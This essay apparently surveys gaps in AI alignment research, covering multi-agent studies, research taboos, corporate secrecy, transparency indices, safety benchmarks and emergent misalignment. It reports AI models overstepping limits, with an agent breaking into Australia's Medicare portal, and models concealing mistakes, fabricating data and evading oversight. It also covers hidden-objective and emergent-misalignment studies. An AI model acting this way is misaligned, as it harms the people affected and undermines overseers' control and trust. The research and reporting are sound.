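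Each coder had kept to their own assignment, and nobody oversaw the work as a whole. A question that belongs to neither of two research agendas can be overlooked in the same way.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. A single Opus 5 agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to set priorities helped teams of every size.

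A lead agent did not help when agents placed group orders and bookings. One user made a special request, which usually reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the message in only 47–67% of cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, while simply trying again fixed 46%. A single agent does better partly because it sees every request at once, but strangers who share a booking system may have no way to appoint one.

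These studies also begin to address whether agents built on the same model make the same mistakes, a question on which Bengio and colleagues said evidence was lacking. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to share access to resources. When each agent in a group received a different number, one model's groups completed an average of 7.25 of 8 jobs, compared with 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The agents made nearly the same choices overall in both conditions, so the difference came from how the choices were spread within each group, which a test of one agent could not have shown.

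Two or three good results do not show that marginal questions usually pay off, because people hear less about the ones that led nowhere.

### Looking where the light is

Questions about teams of agents are easy to start on, since anyone with enough computing power can run the experiment and count the results. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field has drifted towards questions like these and away from more important ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compared the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

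His main explanation is selection. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows, even about things that people cannot check. Bob works on debate. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

This can change a field even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of the first group give up but only 10% of the second. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems (50 × 0.4³) and 36 on the easy ones (50 × 0.9³). More than 90% of the remaining researchers are then working on easy problems, regardless of which problems matter more.

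Wentworth also thinks that people turn away from problems they don't know how to approach. In his example, Carol realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She can't think of any way to begin, so she goes back to something easier and finds a justification afterwards. He suggests that a company executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer whichever theory of safety seems to allow it.

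Wentworth assumes that most of the field is under the streetlight and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He accepts that, under the selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The claim about flinching is speculation about other people's minds, and it is hard to refute because any reason they give can count as a rationalisation. One later reviewer replied that much of what he criticises is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. Another found the idea of flinching insightful, but thought people can also do great work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem.

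Work on the hard questions has also had failures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, spent years on a private project to find new foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on the usual way of training neural networks. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Without experiments to correct them, researchers can follow a wrong idea for a long time. Experimental work fails too, but the teams that tested sparse autoencoders found their tool's weaknesses by comparing it with simpler ones.

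People disagree about how much to conclude from MIRI's failure. In the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective of the field, an early contributor to agent foundations doubts that this research has much to do with the AI systems people are building now. Another commenter answers that few people have seriously tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence. Both could be right. One institute's failure is weak evidence that a problem has no solution, especially when outsiders could not see what it tried. But it is a reason for funders to ask how the people making the next attempt would find out that it was going wrong.

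### How sociologists have studied taboos

Nobody in Wentworth's story fears a penalty. To find out whether scientists do, the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 American academics in 2002 and 2003 about "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce. They included microbiologists, sociologists, and drug and alcohol researchers, but only one computer scientist. Kempner asked for examples from their fields, and whether they or their colleagues had ever avoided a topic because it seemed off limits.

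CBS News reported in 2005, when the first results came out, that half the researchers studied felt constrained by formal limits such as laws, and even more by unspoken rules. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011), the fullest account, adds that the most common constraint was the expectation of a penalty. Researchers learned where the limits were from stories about colleagues. One described a scientist who studied whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, lost his state funding and left the field.

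Asking the same people about their principles would have missed this, because about 90% disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clash with society's norms. The interviews may overrepresent people with a story to tell, since only 43% of those approached took part and they knew the subject in advance. Kempner and colleagues also point out that participants could not report questions that had never occurred to them.

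Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health had come under political attack. The agency defended the grants and withdrew none. Even so, about half of the scientists said they now left controversial words out of their applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics. About 10% had become more determined to finish their work. According to Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?*, 82 people answered the survey, and the words they avoided included "needle exchange" and "harm reduction". A threat can therefore lead researchers to censor themselves even if nobody carries it out. It can also make a topic look more neglected than it is, because a keyword search misses scientists who continue the same research under different wording.

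### Candidates in alignment

AI welfare may be an unwelcome topic because so few conference papers address it, although the low count has several other possible explanations. Researchers might worry that colleagues would laugh at them for taking a chatbot's interests seriously. But at least one large developer, Anthropic, pays people to study the question. Evidence of a taboo would have to include researchers who wanted to work on AI welfare and were afraid to.

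Discussing a halt to AI development is not taboo in the field as a whole. The moratorium proposed in 2023 had broad support, and MIRI has since turned from technical research towards policy. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change, arguing that people who cannot speed up alignment have to slow down AI capabilities.

Some people avoid calling for a pause because they think it would backfire. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo supports public advocacy for strong governance but thinks campaigns to "pause AI" risk making a worse outcome more likely. A reader asked him to mention his conflict of interest, and he agreed. The reader recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google, and more cynical again after leaving. If employment changes what people sincerely believe, a company's staff can stop discussing an idea without being afraid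 to raise it. Confidential interviews would not detect this, because the staff would honestly say they thought the idea was bad.

The most direct evidence of a taboo is testimony about criticizing one's employer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications before publication. This "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", he said, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company may not let them publish. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. His account matches what Kempner heard about expected penalties. But it comes from one person at one company, and people who left unhappy may be more likely to talk to a journalist.

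Criticism of funders is easy to find. Transformer criticises the insularity of a field that its own main funder supports, and commenters on *What just happened* blame Open Philanthropy for funding OpenAI. These critics may be people who have little to lose by speaking, or who care enough to take the risk, like the 10% in Kempner's survey. A more important question is whether researchers who depend on a single funder criticise it less than equally well-informed people who do not.

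A community can also decide openly to avoid a subject because discussing it might do harm. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, once deleted a post containing a thought experiment he considered dangerous, and commenters still disagree about whether he was right. One thinks hardly anyone would remember the post if he had left it alone. A researcher in Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023) accepts that such restraint could be laudable if scientists could predict the effects of their findings, but doubts that they can. In alignment, the argument for restraint is strongest for detailed instructions, such as how to make a pathogen, and much weaker for general questions, such as whether a company should build its next model.

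### Telling fear from judgement

No single observation separates these explanations, but they predict different things. The predictions below are not from any of the studies.

| Why few people work on a question | What they would say in confidence | What would happen if an independent funder offered secure, long-term grants |
|---|---|---|
| It seems off topic | "Other people study that" | People from neighbouring fields would apply |
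| It is taboo | "I would like to, but it would cost me" | People already in the field would apply, if the grant protected them |
| It seems unpromising | "I looked into it and don't expect progress" | Few people would offer a convincing plan |
| Progress is too slow to keep people | "I tried and got nowhere" | People would apply and stay longer than before |

People may not trust a promise of confidentiality, especially in a field where many of them know each other. A list experiment gets around this by never asking anyone for a direct answer. Half of the participants see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have dropped a project because I feared my employer's or funder's reaction". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, then about

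2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3

or 30% of people have dropped a project for that reason, although nobody has admitted it. If only 10% say so when asked directly, fear probably affects the answers as well as the research.

The method needs many participants. If answers typically vary by about one statement, 200 people in each half would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points would require more than 6,000 people in total. In a field as small as alignment, the method could detect a widespread taboo but not one that affects a few dozen employees at a single company.

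Comparing what those employees work on before and after they leave would be more useful. If many of them take up the same question within months, they probably wanted to ask it before they left. Some may have left in order to ask it, so the comparison should include people who lost their jobs in a reorganisation and did not choose when to leave.

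## Which gaps do secrecy and commercial incentives produce?

Some gaps in alignment research are structural, meaning that they persist mainly because of incentives, secrecy or rules, although research or disclosure could close them. For example, researchers who leave an AI company can study any question they like, but they usually have to leave its data and unpublished results behind.

A company can produce a structural gap by skipping unprofitable research, keeping its results to itself, holding data that nobody else can see, or avoiding questions because knowing the answers would make it liable. Outsiders can't easily tell these apart, because in each case they find no paper. But a grant to an outside researcher would help mainly with unprofitable research, and would do little when a company already has the result but hasn't published it.

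### Research that does not pay

If companies neglect questions because answering them is unprofitable, their research should follow their commercial interests, and people with other interests should choose different questions. Two reviews of published papers each test part of this prediction.

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

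| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
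| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

They then considered how much each category would help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback does well on all three. It makes chatbots less likely to insult people or explain how to commit crimes. It also makes them much more helpful, so companies would want it even if nobody cared about safety. Multi-agent safety does worse, because when several companies' agents cause harm together, it is hard to say whose fault it was. Research on model organisms could even hurt the company that does it, because a paper about a model deliberately made deceptive might alarm the public or bring regulation closer.

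This analysis relies on Delaney and colleagues' judgement of the incentives. They left out the values of staff and leaders, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce the risks of AI. They also acknowledge that the zero for multi-agent safety is too low. Their search missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between agents, partly because the title contained none of the keywords.

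Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted that companies would keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Two years later, the prediction looks wrong for model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on bad advice to learn why the bad behaviour spread to unrelated subjects. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might be an exception, but not that OpenAI might be.

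It is harder to tell whether the prediction held for multi-agent safety. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the 2026 studies of agents that wrote hospital software and shared computing budgets. But Delaney and colleagues counted a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation, so the fellows' work might not count. The prediction seems to have held for safety by design, where the UK government, not a company, committed £59 million to one programme.

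One likely reason for the misses is a change in incentives. Companies now sell agents that work in teams, so teamwork failures are product faults. Delaney and colleagues anticipated this change but thought that uncertainty about blame might still hold back the research.

Strauss and colleagues compare companies with universities, which have less to lose from bad news about chatbots. In their sample, the companies' safety papers concentrated on work before a model's release, mainly alignment and testing, while academics did most of the research on ethics and bias. Only about 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

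That 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527, after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions), not of their safety papers. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, so commercial incentives probably don't explain most of the neglect. The effect of those incentives is clearer in individual topics.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
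|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and other influences on behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to hallucinations and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, as universities did, but only a third as large a share to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. We would expect this if companies study what is useful to them, although the numbers are small and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. The search found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families were already suing Character.ai over both.

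### Results that stay inside the company

Outsiders can't count the results that a company decides not to publish. The evidence has to come from people or documents inside.

In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to excerpts from the story in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its work on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language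 models.

Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy about how to build better models, which may matter little for alignment. More worryingly, Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the published record makes both companies' models look better than they are, and readers can't correct for it.

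All three accounts draw on the same newspaper story, so they count as one piece of evidence. Strauss and colleagues provide some independent support, since they found that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But DeepMind was also changing from a research lab into the maker of a commercial product, Gemini, and its staff may simply have written fewer papers. Even a six-month delay could matter for safety, because by then the company may have replaced the model the paper is about.

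The complaints about OpenAI mostly concern economics and policy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as estimates of how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less acting as the company's advocacy arm. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, announced in 2024 that he was leaving because the limits on publishing had "become too much".

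People who leave over a dispute are not a representative sample of staff. Still, Brundage gave his reasons publicly under his own name. The accounts also fit what a former employee told Transformer about colleagues avoiding projects that the company might not let them publish. None of this shows that OpenAI has suppressed an alignment result.

A register of studies, like the ones medical researchers use for clinical trials, would provide better evidence. If a company registered 20 safety tests before running them and later published the results of 14, outsiders would know that six results were missing and could ask for them.

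### Facts that only the developer has

For some questions, outsiders need records that only developers hold. Strauss and colleagues list conversation logs, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour and internal test results. Independent researchers have to rely on incidents that reach the press and a few collections of chats, many of them old. This may partly explain why only 0.8% of the safety papers in Silva's count use evidence from deployed systems.

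This kind of gap is the easiest to document, because one can ask companies for specific facts and record which ones they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies this way on 100 indicators. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the new average as 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power used in training.

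The fall in the average makes the change look worse than it was. The researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to meet, so the two years are not directly comparable. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, or 86 points in total. The other nine companies therefore averaged about

(13 × 41 − 86) / 9 ≈ 50

so roughly half of the 17-point drop comes from adding companies that disclose little. This is only approximate, because the 2024 average also included some companies that the researchers did not score again. But some companies did become less open. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

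Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes these patterns mainly to individual companies' priorities rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM and xAI score differently despite working in the same industry, which supports this view. But companies in one industry can have different customers, and the four that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may require this information before they buy, so incentives could still explain part of the difference.

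Training computation is a clear example of a fact that companies know but don't publish. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could release the numbers immediately. In September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the public to know more about the technology. A company might object that the number would help its competitors, which is a reason for secrecy rather than a technical obstacle.

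Developers do not have all the records either. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a Future of Life Institute index that ranked Anthropic first among nine companies. News reports had linked Anthropic's technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. When a journalist asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about this, he said he did not know how the system had been used. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people who used the company's app but not businesses that built products on its models. A rule that requires only developers to disclose will miss records that only their customers hold.

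### A breach that took 84 days to report

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its own models under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that models had tried to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission during training or testing. The framework also covers attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

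The best-documented delay involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay.

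Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives enough dates to divide the timeline into periods. It draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's account.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August | About 58 days | Nobody at OpenAI had noticed, according to the company |
| Mid-August to 10 September | About 26 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
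| 10 to 22 September | 12 days | The agency responsible had OpenAI's email but had not yet asked for details |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test records after another incident in July. It says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, based on emails and text messages.

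If OpenAI's dates are right, it withheld what it knew for only 26 of the 84 days and was itself ignorant for the other 58. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach would have shortened only the 26 days. To shorten the other 58, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better or search its records sooner.

### Reasons not to look

A company might fail to notice a breach because it chose not to look. Convincing evidence would be a record of a manager or lawyer rejecting a proposed test or search because of what it might find. The Medicare dates alone can't show that OpenAI chose not to look, since it may have lacked good tools for searching its records.

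The motive is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious fault. A test that would find the fault costs $1 million, and fixing it costs $20 million. If the company releases a faulty model, there is a 50% chance that it will do harm and cost the company $100 million in damages. Without the test, the company can expect to pay

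0.1 × 0.5 × $100 million = $5 million

With the test, it can expect to pay

$1 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $3 million

so it should test. Now suppose that courts halve the damages if the company didn't know about the fault. The expected cost of not testing falls to $2.5 million, and it becomes cheaper not to look.

Delaney and colleagues raise this worry about model organisms, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company had already demonstrated the danger. Strauss and colleagues apply similar reasoning to records of how people use AI systems, and call companies' opacity an "economically rational response" to competition and the risk of lawsuits. Both groups argue from motive, and neither documents a company that decided not to look. The motive may also be weaker than it seems, since courts can often hold a company liable for dangers it should have found.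 Companies also sometimes search hard for problems. Anthropic, for example, widened its search for break-ins by its models and found one it had missed.

Government investigations can uncover the records that would settle the matter. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Historians have learned a lot about what tobacco companies knew because lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. But the commission may never publish what it finds, and employees who expect a subpoena may write less down.

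### When secrecy is justified

Some findings are dangerous to publish. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords and bank transfers. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, and they said they had restricted access to the findings while adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside a few labs.

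In alignment research, too, a paper that explains how a safeguard resists attacks may help attackers get around it. Delaney and colleagues therefore suspect that companies do more work on robustness than the ten papers they have published suggest.

This argument is much stronger for withholding methods than for withholding the fact that something happened. A company can usually say that it found a weakness, when it did so and how serious it was, without explaining how to exploit it. It can also privately warn the people affected. Telling Australian officials about a weakness in their portal would not have helped an attacker.

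Companies also publish a lot. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues studied, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers on generative AI, compared with 12% for universities. Some of what companies publish is unflattering. Google's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes the accidental penalty after which a model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned, and DeepMind researchers posted their disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, praise Anthropic's reports on how people misuse its models. One describes a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it.)

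Strauss and colleagues object that such reports focus on malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. The criticism is fair, because exposing someone else's wrongdoing harms a company less than exposing its own mistakes. It applies less to OpenAI's incident reports, which are about its own models. OpenAI even said alongside the first six that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Outsiders still can't tell from these publications how much bad news the companies withhold.

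### Unknowable or undisclosed?

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that AI companies benefit when people confuse what nobody can know with what the companies have not found out or won't reveal. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology", after agnotology, the study of how people produce ignorance. In her abstract for Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more research could remove, from stochastic uncertainty, which is inherent. She argues that companies blur the two, which makes self-serving secrecy look technically inevitable.

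Nelson also mentions "selective transparency" in the abstract for an earlier version of the talk, Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson*. *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a commentary on a third version, gives examples of what companies know but keep from the public: unpublished red-teaming results, internal monitoring logs, and information about a model's testing that appears only on the day the model is released, too late for outsiders to comment beforehand.

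These examples don't fit either kind of uncertainty, because somebody already has the answer. A chatbot's developer knows how much computing power it used in training, and could find out how often the chatbot gives harmful advice by checking a sample of real conversations. But it can't try every possible conversation to see whether any would make the chatbot explain how to build a nerve agent. "These systems are black boxes" is a reasonable reply only to that last question.

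Randomness is also a weak excuse. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so nobody can predict a particular reply, but its developer can measure how often something goes wrong. If 12 of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contain harmful advice, the rate is about 0.12%, with a margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points.

It is harder to show that companies blur these questions deliberately. Nelson draws on company statements, media coverage and academic literature, which can show confusion but are weaker evidence of intent. Many researchers at these companies really don't understand how their models work, and have published papers saying so. *Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (Society + Technology at UW, 2025) reports that Nelson compares AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The comparison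 would be much stronger if internal documents showed that an AI company knew the answer to a question it told the public nobody could answer.

Journalists and regulators can use her distinction without proving intent. They can ask a company whether anyone on its staff could answer the question today and, if not, what it would take to find out.

### What disclosure rules can reveal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach probably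 would not have qualified. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported it to California and not to Australia, and the public would have seen only an anonymised annual summary.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, which should narrow one of the gaps the transparency index found. Regulators can ask how much computing power a developer used in training. The EU could therefore obtain the numbers Ritchie wants, but the public might never see them.

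Incident reports reveal failures that a company has noticed, so researchers need access to ordinary records to find out how often models fail without anyone noticing. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of developers' logs and accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements, while regulators could demand the rest. A safe harbour would protect companies from some liability for what they share, much as US law protects banks that report suspicious transactions. It would also weaken companies' motive to avoid looking for failures. But if the protection were too broad, a company could disclose a fault, escape liability and have less reason to fix it. Users' privacy is another difficulty, since even anonymised conversations can identify people.

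Employees can reveal things that no log contains, such as a manager's decision to cancel a test. California's act protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The EU has extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. Neither law would clearly protect an economist who told the public about an unpublished estimate of job losses, because declining to publish a paper is usually legal.

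Disclosure rules cannot produce research that nobody has done. Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments, philanthropists and universities may have to fund research on subjects that companies have little reason to study. Research on teams of agents is fairly easy to fund, because outsiders can run experiments on models that anyone can buy access to. It is much harder to fund research on how chatbots affect their users, because the funder would also have to secure access to the companies' data.

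## Can unknown unknowns be found or estimated in advance?

Unknown unknowns are questions nobody has thought of yet, so regulators can't demand answers to them and funders can't pay for any. People can still search in ways that don't depend on knowing what they will find. They can also use the failures they have seen to estimate how many kinds of failure they have missed, as ecologists do with unseen species.

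### What safety tests look for

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and recorded which kinds of risk each one tests for. They searched conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI fairness, along with preprints, for papers with words such as "safety" or "bias" and "benchmark" in the title or abstract. They removed unsuitable papers by hand and coded the rest in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. A second person checked each decision.

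To sort the benchmarks, they adapted the matrix of known and unknown unknowns.

| Category | What the benchmark looks for | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures, with an established test | Toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Failures that people expect but can't yet describe exactly | New ways around a model's refusals | 33 (16%) |
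| Unknown knowns | Problems that other specialists have documented but safety tests overlook | Worse results on data unlike the training data | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | Harm that arises only when agents interact | 2 (1%) |

("Unknown known" has a different meaning here from Kerwin's, which was tacit knowledge.)

These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't show that people understand 81% of the dangers or that unforeseen ones are rare. Fifty benchmarks might all measure the same bias, and a single open-ended test might find ten new failures. Some of the imbalance also comes from the benchmark format. Most benchmarks give every model the same questions so that people can compare the scores, which makes them a poor way to look for unforeseen failures. Researchers who look for those often publish audits or incident reports instead, which the review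 didn't cover.

The categories also change over time. One of the two benchmarks in the last row used language models to write its test questions, and it revealed sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Testing for sycophancy today means testing for a known known. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as "indicative trends".

They also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks stated the limits of what they covered. This may matter more than the two in the last row, because a reader who doesn't know what a test left out can easily take a good score as evidence about the omitted parts too.

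### How one surprise came to light

In February 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a small Berkeley nonprofit, and several other institutions reported a failure that hardly anyone seems to have expected. They had fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for coding help, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But its output also included dangerous advice in response to harmless questions, claims that AI should enslave humans, and praise for Nazi ideology.

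On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The rate depends on the questions, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives 5.9% for a larger set. The researchers call the effect "emergent misalignment". It didn't appear when they trained the model on secure code, and it mostly disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

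Jan Betley, who first noticed the effect, tells the story in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*. The team was studying whether models can describe what their training has taught them. An earlier attempt to use insecure code had failed because OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file. Betley tried again with a version that the check accepted, and then:

1. He asked the new model how aligned it was with human values, although the experiment was only about its code. It rated itself much lower than the original model did. Quanta Magazine gives the score as 40 out of 100.
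2. He told his colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused.
3. They asked for its "three thoughts about humans and AIs", and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

The team could easily have missed the effect. Betley doesn't know why he asked the first question. With 2,000 training examples the effect is very weak, and the final wording of the "three thoughts" question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who asked ten times would see nothing wrong in

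0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of cases. The refusal in the second step could also have ended the investigation. Models trained this way usually go on refusing openly harmful requests, so a standard test of refusals might have shown nothing wrong.

Evans, who leads Truthful AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that predicted emergent misalignment. His team also ran what he calls "a little survey", asking people to predict the result without telling them what it was, and the respondents did not expect it. An informal survey can't show that nobody had ever asked the question. Even so, emergent misalignment is about as clear an example of an unknown unknown as alignment research has.

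After the team published, other researchers could look for the effect on purpose. Some found misalignment rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical advice and similar data. Anthropic researchers made the set-up more realistic by letting a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, and it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to code.

But developers who know about a type of failure can still miss cases of it. In the same interview, from mid-2026, Evans describes "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic trains to answer every request so that its staff can measure dangerous capabilities. Some of these models had recently been found to be somewhat misaligned, which Anthropic had not intended. Evans thinks that training them to help with harmful activities probably made their character worse in general. If so, more than a year after the first report, Anthropic had been using models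 with the same kind of fault without realising it.

### Searching without a list

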